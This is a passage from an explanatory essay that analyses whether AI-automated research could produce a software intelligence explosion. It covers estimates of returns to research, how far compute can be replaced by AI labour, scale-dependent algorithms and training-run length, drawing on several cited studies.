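Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and algorithms have become four times as efficient, the same effort produces half the growth rate as before. The exponent λ measures how much a larger effort helps at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The speed Y from the CES formula can replace I when research needs both compute and labour.

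The returns to research are *r* = λ/β. When progress is steady, *r* is also the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 15 per cent, *r* is 1.5.

Suppose that efficiency doubles every 180 days today, that λ is 1, and that AI labour then becomes so plentiful that research runs at a ceiling of 32 times today's speed. The first doubling takes less than six days. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before, and because effort can no longer grow, it also takes twice as long. The next four doublings take 11, 23, 45 and 90 days, and the sixth takes 180 days, the same as today. By the time the sixth begins, nearly half a year has passed and algorithms have become 32 times as efficient. If *r* is 2, progress takes about 14 months to fall back to today's pace, by which time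 algorithms have become about 1,000 times as efficient.

Progress keeps accelerating only if research effort grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research and compute matters only because they run on it. Research effort is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency, as in the toy model with the papers. Replacing I with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as algorithms improve if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

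This is the same condition that Cunningham and colleagues give, written in different symbols. Better algorithms have a direct effect of 1 − β on discovery, and the feedback loop adds λ, so the total exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β. Small differences in *r* have large effects. If the first doubling takes 30 days and *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, as in the earlier example of a fizzle.

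### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software, including satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming solvers, which find the best solution under a set of linear constraints.

| Software | Period | Measure of research effort | Estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 2013–2024 | tests run per day | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
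| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. That estimate has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues took the rate of progress from a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled every two years.

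Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of tests. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of progress and a count of authors. They combined these with broad prior assumptions, so they could not check whether the equation fits those fields. Counting a different group of researchers could also change the results.

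The chess estimate also differs from the others in that it measures effort by the number of tests run on computers. It therefore describes the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking, and doesn't directly show what would happen if the number of researchers grew but the number of tests did not.

A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as if progress were steady. For Stockfish this gives 55 per cent divided by 23 per cent, or 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. Eth and Davidson use the simple method for algorithms in general. They divide a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by 7 per cent annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and get about 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this figure, and the Stockfish result supports their caution.

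Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that some of the estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency. An explosion in the number of AI researchers requires models that take less compute to run, but the vision data measure training compute and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess data and concludes that the data overall are consistent with a software-only explosion but not strong evidence for one.

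Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the returns. They start from an *r* of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it, perhaps by up to a factor of two, to account for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as scaffolding and running models faster. They think new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for *r* is therefore about 1 to 4. They expect it to fall eventually, because there must be some physical limit to what a fixed stock of hardware can do. *r* is more likely to be above 1 if AI systems automate research while that limit is still far away.

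### Returns when only labour grows

The estimates based on author counts attribute all progress to researchers and none to growth in compute, so Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware. They present this range as a best guess rather than a calculated result.

The Cobb–Douglas function with α = 0.5 suggests how large the reduction should be. If compute and labour grew at the same rate in the past, each contributed half of the growth in research effort, so labour growing alone would have half the measured returns. This matches Eth and Davidson's reduction. If compute grew three times as fast as labour, it contributed three-quarters of the growth, and labour alone would have only a quarter of the measured returns. Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4 would then shrink to 0.25 to 1, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

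When ρ is negative, the returns to labour also fall as labour grows. With compute fixed and α = 0.5, progress accelerates only if *r*, the return to research when compute and labour grow together, is greater than 1 + L^(−ρ). The table shows this threshold at different amounts of labour.

| Labour compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
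| 100 × | 2 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 × | 2 | 5.0 | 16.8 |

This may explain Epoch AI's claim about manufacturing, whose derivation Davidson could not identify. If AI research had the same σ as a US factory, *r* would have to be above 3.5, near the top of Eth and Davidson's original range, for acceleration to last until labour had grown tenfold. At ρ = −0.2, an *r* of 4 would sustain acceleration until labour had grown 243-fold. Research on problems of a given difficulty would then go 7.6 times as fast as today, but the problems would have become harder. If all the extra labour came from better algorithms, and λ were 1, the algorithms' efficiency would be growing only 1.9 times as fast as at the start.

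These thresholds assume that K does not change. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for useful experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow together and *r* > 1 is enough for an explosion at every value of ρ. The disagreement over near-frontier experiments therefore matters more than the exact value of σ in manufacturing. Epoch AI warns that software progress may not greatly reduce the compute that the necessary experiments use, in which case the condition *r* > 1 overstates the case for an explosion.

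Cunningham and colleagues apply their condition to recent AI systems. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they calculate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, and they find signs that it is increasing. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimate may also be too high, because faster engineering speeds up research as a whole less when a lack of chips delays experiments.

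## What does the evidence say about replacing compute with AI labour?

Epoch AI took its value of σ from US factories because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu produced a first estimate in August 2025 by comparing what four AI companies paid for staff and for compute. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. They use 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

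### Estimating σ from prices

A company's purchases give a clue to how easily it can replace people with compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily make the switch will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs a fixed amount of compute for each researcher will keep the ratio as it was. If every company chooses the cheapest combination for the research it wants to do, the CES formula leads to

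*ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant*

where K is research compute, L the number of employees, w the average wage and p the price of compute. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. Compute per employee then rises about threefold if σ is 0.5, tenfold if σ is 1 and a hundredfold if σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu had to estimate most of these quantities. Their headcounts include operations and product staff. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and mostly from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. They priced compute at cloud rental rates for the chips that each company probably had at the time. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of each company's training compute in every year, the ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

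The true ratio may be very different. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs in 2024. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant in the equation changes, but a shift in the true ratio over the decade would distort the estimate of σ.

### Opposite results from the same data

When Whitfill and Wu use raw compute as K, they estimate a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead use the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

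An example with invented numbers shows how both results follow from the same history. Over some years, the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages. A laboratory's largest training run and its research compute both grow a thousandfold, while its staff grows tenfold. Compute per employee therefore rises a hundredfold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2.

But a trial run at 1 per cent of the size of the largest run now takes a thousand times as many operations, and costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. The laboratory can still run as many of these trials as before, but it has ten times as many employees, so the number of trials per employee has fallen tenfold. A tenfold fall in response to a hundredfold rise in relative price gives a σ of 0.5. If the laboratory could easily replace these experiments with people, it would have cut the number per employee much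 more sharply.

The next table gives σ for the main analysis and several variations. The standard errors in brackets allow for uncertainty in the data. The range within two standard errors of an estimate should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

| Version | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
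| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

In the main analysis, the range for near-frontier experiments reaches about 0.7, so it does not exclude the manufacturing estimate. Neither range includes values from 0.83 to 1, which correspond to the ρ values Davidson considers most likely.

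Whitfill and Wu describe all the variations as qualitatively similar to the main results, but in the last row, which calculates compute prices differently, σ for raw compute falls from 2.58 to 0.89. In their model, which holds research compute fixed, a σ below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that condition implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. The lower estimate makes less practical difference than this suggests, because it is within one standard error of 1, and even if it is exactly right, the ceiling on research speed is about 325 times today's speed when α is 0.5.

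Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, adding training compute to the equation should leave σ unchanged, but σ drops from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weak because research compute in their data is always one-third of training compute. The added variable therefore contains the quantity the equation is supposed to explain, and it could displace the effect of prices even if the raw-compute version were correct. The fixed ratio also means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They concede that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

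Whitfill and Wu's findings are inconclusive, according to a September 2026 paper that they both co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues. The paper cites the quality of the data and the fact that nobody knows whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. K, the compute input, should be measured in near-frontier experiments if they do and in raw compute if they don't.

Better data from 2014 to 2024 would still not cover the conditions that full automation would create. Compute became cheap and plentiful relative to staff in those years, whereas full automation would make labour plentiful relative to compute. The data also treat all employees as equally capable, so they don't show the effect of smarter or faster researchers.

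### The record of near-frontier experiments

The history of AI is also evidence about which of the two versions is right. Davidson argues in his note for Forethought that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it did not.

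Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010 in the compute used for large training runs, and recent growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the stock of AI chips. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64.

The world's total may be the wrong measure, though, because the leading laboratories' share of the chips could have grown. In the comments on the Forethought note, Davidson guesses that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run has fallen only slightly or not changed. He also guesses that research labour has grown about a hundredfold in a decade, but only tenfold after adjusting for lower average quality and duplicated work.

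Even at the manufacturing value of ρ = −0.4, research with ten times the labour and half the experiments would go about 1.5 times as fast as at the start of the decade. With the same tenfold labour but a seventh of the experiments, it would go half as fast as at the start of the decade. Strong complementarity is therefore compatible with a small decline in near-frontier experiments but much harder to reconcile with a large one.

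Avoiding a slowdown in research is not enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, however, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as one estimate for language models suggests, and that over ten years labour grew tenfold while near-frontier experiments stayed constant. At ρ = −0.4, research effort would have grown 2.4-fold. For efficiency to improve 59,000-fold as a result, the returns to research, *r*, would have to be about 12. Estimates of *r* for various kinds of software lie between 0.8 and 3.5.

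Growth in total compute is the best answer to this. If larger training runs opened up new discoveries, as Eth and Davidson accept, that would explain steady progress without a large increase in research effort. But it would also make the past a poor guide to a software-only explosion. It is also uncertain whether progress was steady. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call the evidence for this quite weak, because researchers have only average growth rates and cannot tell whether progress sped up or slowed down within the periods they cover.

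Measuring compute by its raw amount fits the historical data more easily. Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. They guess that two-thirds of research spending went to compute and the rest to staff. Weighting the growth in compute and staff by these shares gives an *r* of just under 1, in line with other estimates.

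But this makes a software intelligence explosion less likely. In a Cobb–Douglas function, where σ is 1, increasing labour alone yields only a third of those returns, or about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1. An explosion would then also require better algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need. Even then, with returns just under 1, the outcome would be very close.

A commenter on the Forethought note gave figures for the argument that staff should already be the bottleneck if K is raw compute and σ is low. Since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and human labour by three or four. Davidson found this persuasive and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if K is raw compute. Another commenter objected that compute also became far cheaper over those years, so the quantities mean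 little without the prices.

### How much compute did past innovations need?

Research papers give more direct evidence of how much compute it takes to find a better algorithm. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations in its experiments and recorded the capacity of the hardware.

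The experiments for the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. A single Nvidia H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without a full training run. They may still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading a model over many chips, needed a system about as powerful as 50 H100s.

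About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, among innovations with more than negligible compute needs, the operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), compared with four- to fivefold for large training runs. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, the compute used in experiments behind a typical innovation halved as a fraction of a large run about every 14 months. This supports Davidson's view that researchers can learn from runs that are ever smaller relative to the largest ones.

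The published experiments are only part of the work, though. Barnett could not count failed attempts that never appeared in a paper, and counted only the paper that introduced each innovation, leaving out later tests at larger scale. The catalogue also omits the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finds that the innovations that most improve large models take the most compute to find and validate. Half of the innovations might therefore account for much less than half of the progress.

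Failed attempts may matter more than the compute each success needs. If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation to take 1,000 H100s and, unless its compute needs are negligible, 10^24 operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would finish in about a month. A company with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could run 850 such projects at once on half of its chips, or about 10,000 a year.

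If one project in a hundred succeeds, an invented rate, the company gets 100 innovations a year. Labour could replace compute if AI researchers chose better ideas, since doubling the success rate would produce as many innovations as doubling the chips for these projects. Barnett's data cannot show whether AI researchers could do this, because the data come from years when leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to economise.

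### What do researchers expect?

Researchers who run experiments may have a better sense of how much compute they could save. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with researchers about a future with abundant AI labour. They expected waiting for experiments to hold back progress, but thought AI could get considerably more out of limited compute by removing subtle bugs, stopping runs early and choosing better projects. They thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, though they emphasised how uncertain they were.

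If these speeds are ceilings and α is 0.5, σ is between 0.5 and 0.81, which is closer to the factory estimates than to Davidson's. But the interviews were about abundant labour, and research reaches its ceiling only with unlimited labour. With a thousand times today's labour, research would go 10 times as fast at a σ of 0.83 and 18 times as fast at 0.91, so the higher answers also fit Davidson's range.

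The eight researchers guessed how large the gain would be if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there. Their median guess was sixfold, slightly more than the 5.7-fold ceiling estimated from manufacturing for any number of ordinary researchers.

A commenter on Davidson's note, posted on Forethought's behalf to the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with a thought experiment instead of a survey. Imagine a company with OpenAI's resources whose researchers think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher only matches OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI, and would be surprised if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Much better researchers might therefore bring another tenfold gain.

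Davidson replies in the same Forethought discussion that the slow company might have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more compute. He still thinks the slow-company argument is probably the best one against treating near-frontier experiments as a hard limit. Even slow researchers could benefit from more chips, for example by running an automated search through many model designs.

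Opinions also differ by workplace. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier laboratories. Company researchers could be better judges because they know unpublished results and work at a larger scale, but they also have a professional stake in rapid progress.

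### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill argue that theory and existing data can add little more to the debate. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves an algorithm. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most compute to the people and projects they expect to succeed. A second kind of experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can rely on small experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck.

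Laboratories could measure σ more directly by varying labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both, possibly using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. For example, a laboratory might give some teams ten times as many agents but the same number of chips for experiments. Under the CES formula with α = 0.5, these teams would progress 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1, 2.4 times as fast if σ is 0.71, and no faster if σ is zero.

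The laboratory would also have to vary the size of the model that the teams are trying to improve to find out which definition of K is right. Near-frontier experiments are the right measure if a model ten times as large takes ten times as much experimental compute to improve by the same percentage, and raw compute is the right measure if the larger model takes no more. These experiments would be expensive, and only a few companies have enough chips to run them at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would settle the whole question, partly because the formulas used to interpret them may be wrong.

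In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised experiments among the data they would like from laboratories. As the cheapest alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could reveal a σ near zero, because doubling the researchers alone would then bring no gain. But they could hardly distinguish a σ of 1 from the manufacturing estimate, since the predicted gains from doubling the researchers alone are 41 and 38 per cent.

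Asking managers about very large changes would distinguish these cases better. With a hundredth of today's compute and the same staff, research would be 10 times slower at a σ of 1 and about 26 times slower at 0.71. But managers have no experience of such a cut, so their answers would be less reliable.

Without measurements, modellers have to assume how much compute matters. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* gives experimental compute almost all the weight in research once automation is well advanced. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves a full account of compute to future research.

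## Do better algorithms need larger training runs?

Even if AI researchers could find better algorithms without running experiments, a laboratory would still need compute to train a model with them. Some algorithms save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. If most future improvements are like that, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could find better algorithms but be unable to do a training run large enough to benefit from them.

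In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for such algorithms among the innovations that reduced the compute needed to train language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

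### Where the gains came from

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, and swapped its modern components one at a time for older ones. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, had made training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters, had made it 1.67 times as efficient. Most other changes had improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

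Multiplying these factors overstates their combined effect. Their product was 21.7, but the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer. An old component may work worse in a modern system than in its original one, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was. Other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raise the total to about 76.

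Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to about 29 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. According to their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles each time its compute grows tenfold. A Transformer without the post-2017 components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those components save roughly the same proportion of compute at every size.

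Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends on scale, which is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, which would mean about tenfold each. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs but more and more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from a published formula and assumed that developers had followed the older advice, but for many models it is unclear whether developers did.

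| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | yes |
| Chinchilla balance of model size and text | 3.7× | yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | hardly |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data and innovations missing from the study may explain the difference, or the older estimate may be too high.

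The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. A typical large run in 2023 used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, around 100,000 times as many as the largest experiments in the study. If the difference between the two curves' slopes is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM slope is also less certain than the Transformer slope, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and might have got more out of LSTMs with the same effort. But in all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

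### How scale affects measured progress

With only 10^16 operations, the total gain from better algorithms may be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years. For developers with the largest budgets, the gain is in the thousands. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave about a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, and about 1,300-fold at 2023 levels if the developer also used the Chinchilla balance. Most of that increase required only more chips and no new architecture.

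The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. Both figures are correct, but the first would badly mislead anyone asking how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed stock of chips.

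This also affects estimates of *r*, the returns to research, because they attribute gains from larger runs to research. Cunningham and colleagues use an *r* of 1 for their threshold, a 15 per cent rise in research productivity per ECI point. If a third of the past growth in efficiency came from larger runs, *r* would be 0.67 and the threshold would rise to 23 per cent.

However, a leading laboratory that automated its research today would already have an enormous number of chips. If its AI researchers found a successor to the Transformer with a similar advantage at large scale, the laboratory could get most of that advantage in its next training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on whether researchers can keep finding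 such algorithms after the largest run stops growing.

### Two toy models

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for AI capability C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. The usual assumption is multiplicative:

*C = A · T*

The alternative has a cap:

*C = min(A, T) · T*

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more training compute.

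Suppose A is 10 and T is 100, in arbitrary units. The table shows what happens if AI researchers improve algorithms a hundredfold, and what happens if the laboratory later gets ten times the training compute.

| Situation | A | T | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Algorithms improve 100-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute then grows tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

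At fixed compute, the hundredfold improvement raises capability a hundredfold in the multiplicative model and tenfold in the capped one. If A had started at 100, the same improvement would not have raised capability at all in the capped model.

Even in this pessimistic model, fixed hardware delays the gains from research but need not waste them. In the last row, ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold, because the laboratory can now use the algorithms it already has. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's stock of AI chips, capability would grow about elevenfold a year until the unused algorithms ran out.

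While A is below T, the two formulas give identical results, so data from a period when A and T grew together cannot show which formula is right. Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's experiments "show conclusively" that the multiplicative formula is wrong. The experiments are good evidence that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs changes with scale, at least in small models, but they are not evidence for the capped formula, which Cunningham and colleagues present as an extreme case. The Transformer's measured advantage grows gradually, roughly as the cube root of compute, with no sign of a point at which better algorithms stop helping.

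### Would researchers find other algorithms if compute stood still?

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the capped model, arguing that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A laboratory has little reason to look for an algorithm that needs a thousand times its compute, and could not test it anyway. Nor does it have much reason to perfect training runs at a size it will soon outgrow. If compute stayed fixed for years, researchers might focus on making better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

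Progress since GPT-2 gives this reply some support. The training time needed to match GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' total for large runs works out to only 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The periods differ, and better data, which their total leaves out, may explain part of the progress on GPT-2. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that small models have barely benefited from better algorithms.

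A laboratory with fixed compute would also have to recognise which ideas deserve a large run. Suppose a new algorithm is only 0.8 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^23 operations it is 6.4 times as efficient. A researcher who tests it only at 10^20 will reject it. Tests at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 would give relative efficiencies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, a trend which suggests that the new algorithm would overtake the old one in larger runs.

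Such tests can take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. But they knew in advance that the Transformer had succeeded, and their estimate of its value at large scale remains very uncertain. Researchers may be able to use small runs to pick candidates for a large run, but they may still need the large run.

### How long a training run takes

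Training time is a separate limit. A frontier training run took about three months in 2025, according to Davidson's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, it would improve eightfold during such a run, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

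Developers can choose shorter runs, though. Eth and Davidson describe the length of a run as a compromise between the value of finishing early, the price of compute and other considerations, and expect rapid progress to favour shorter runs. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. A developer wants the best possible model by date t. It trains for a time d with the algorithms available at the start, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every m months:

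*effective compute = chips × d × 2^((t − d)/m)*

For a given finish date, a longer training run uses more compute but has to start earlier, with older algorithms. If the developer's stock of chips is fixed, the best length is m/ln 2, or about 1.44m, where m is the time algorithmic efficiency takes to double. A growing stock of chips is another reason to start later. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency doubles every six months, the best length is about 4.6 months, which is within the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5. With a fixed stock, the best length is about 44 days if efficiency doubles every month and ten days if it doubles every week.

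Shorter runs on the same chips use less compute, so they lose some of the benefit of scale-dependent algorithms. Eth and Davidson's laboratory cuts its run to a third after a thirtyfold gain, which would leave a factor of ten for a better model if the gain did not depend on scale. But if the new algorithm depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer did, it keeps only about 70 per cent of its advantage in the shorter run, and the factor of ten becomes seven. In the capped model, if a laboratory already has more algorithmic efficiency than it can use, cutting T to a third cuts capability to a ninth. The argument for ever shorter runs therefore works well if scale dependence is moderate but fails if it is extreme.

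Davidson's note estimates how much retraining delays the acceleration of AI progress. His median guess is that, with AI doing all the research, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If the laboratory must also retrain its models, it needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of a training run, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two, which is a much larger proportional delay.

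He also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, before labs have shortened their training runs. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

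If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Davidson concludes that the explosion would probably take more than ten months unless training runs had become shorter before it began or improvements that need no retraining were large.

Some of this delay comes from having less compute for research rather than from waiting, because the version with retraining uses half the compute to train the model. However, the spreadsheet assumes that a laboratory can keep training the same model as algorithms improve. A new architecture often requires training a new model from scratch, which would take longer.

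Overlapping training runs does not remove the delay either. A laboratory could divide its chips among three 90-day runs and start one every month. It would then finish a new model each month, but each would be trained with a third of the compute and use algorithms that were three months old by the time it was finished.

### Improvements without a new training run

Better prompts and scaffolding improve an existing model, as does quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. Eth and Davidson add short periods of further training and, possibly, direct changes to parts of the model. If long training runs became the main obstacle, laboratories would have a strong reason to look for more such methods.

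Davidson's no-retraining column covers the case where all progress comes from such improvements. A real laboratory would probably fall between the columns, but nobody knows how many such improvements remain.

Cunningham and colleagues show how faster inference could strengthen the feedback loop. More AI researchers could run on the same chips, and they could look for ways to make inference even faster and for better training methods. Adding this second loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the loop through training is too weak by itself.

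Some of these savings are limited. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, a perfect version could run at most twice as fast. More AI labour may also bring little once the easy savings are gone. The research organisation METR let agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and found that their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Further spending on human labour remained more productive, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so agents with a better model or set-up might get further.

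### Training in 2026

Most of this analysis concerns pretraining. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson noted that later stages of training were becoming longer and more important for capabilities, though still far shorter than pretraining. By August 2026, OpenAI was using enough chips for reinforcement learning on several models that restricting one model visibly shifted work to the others.

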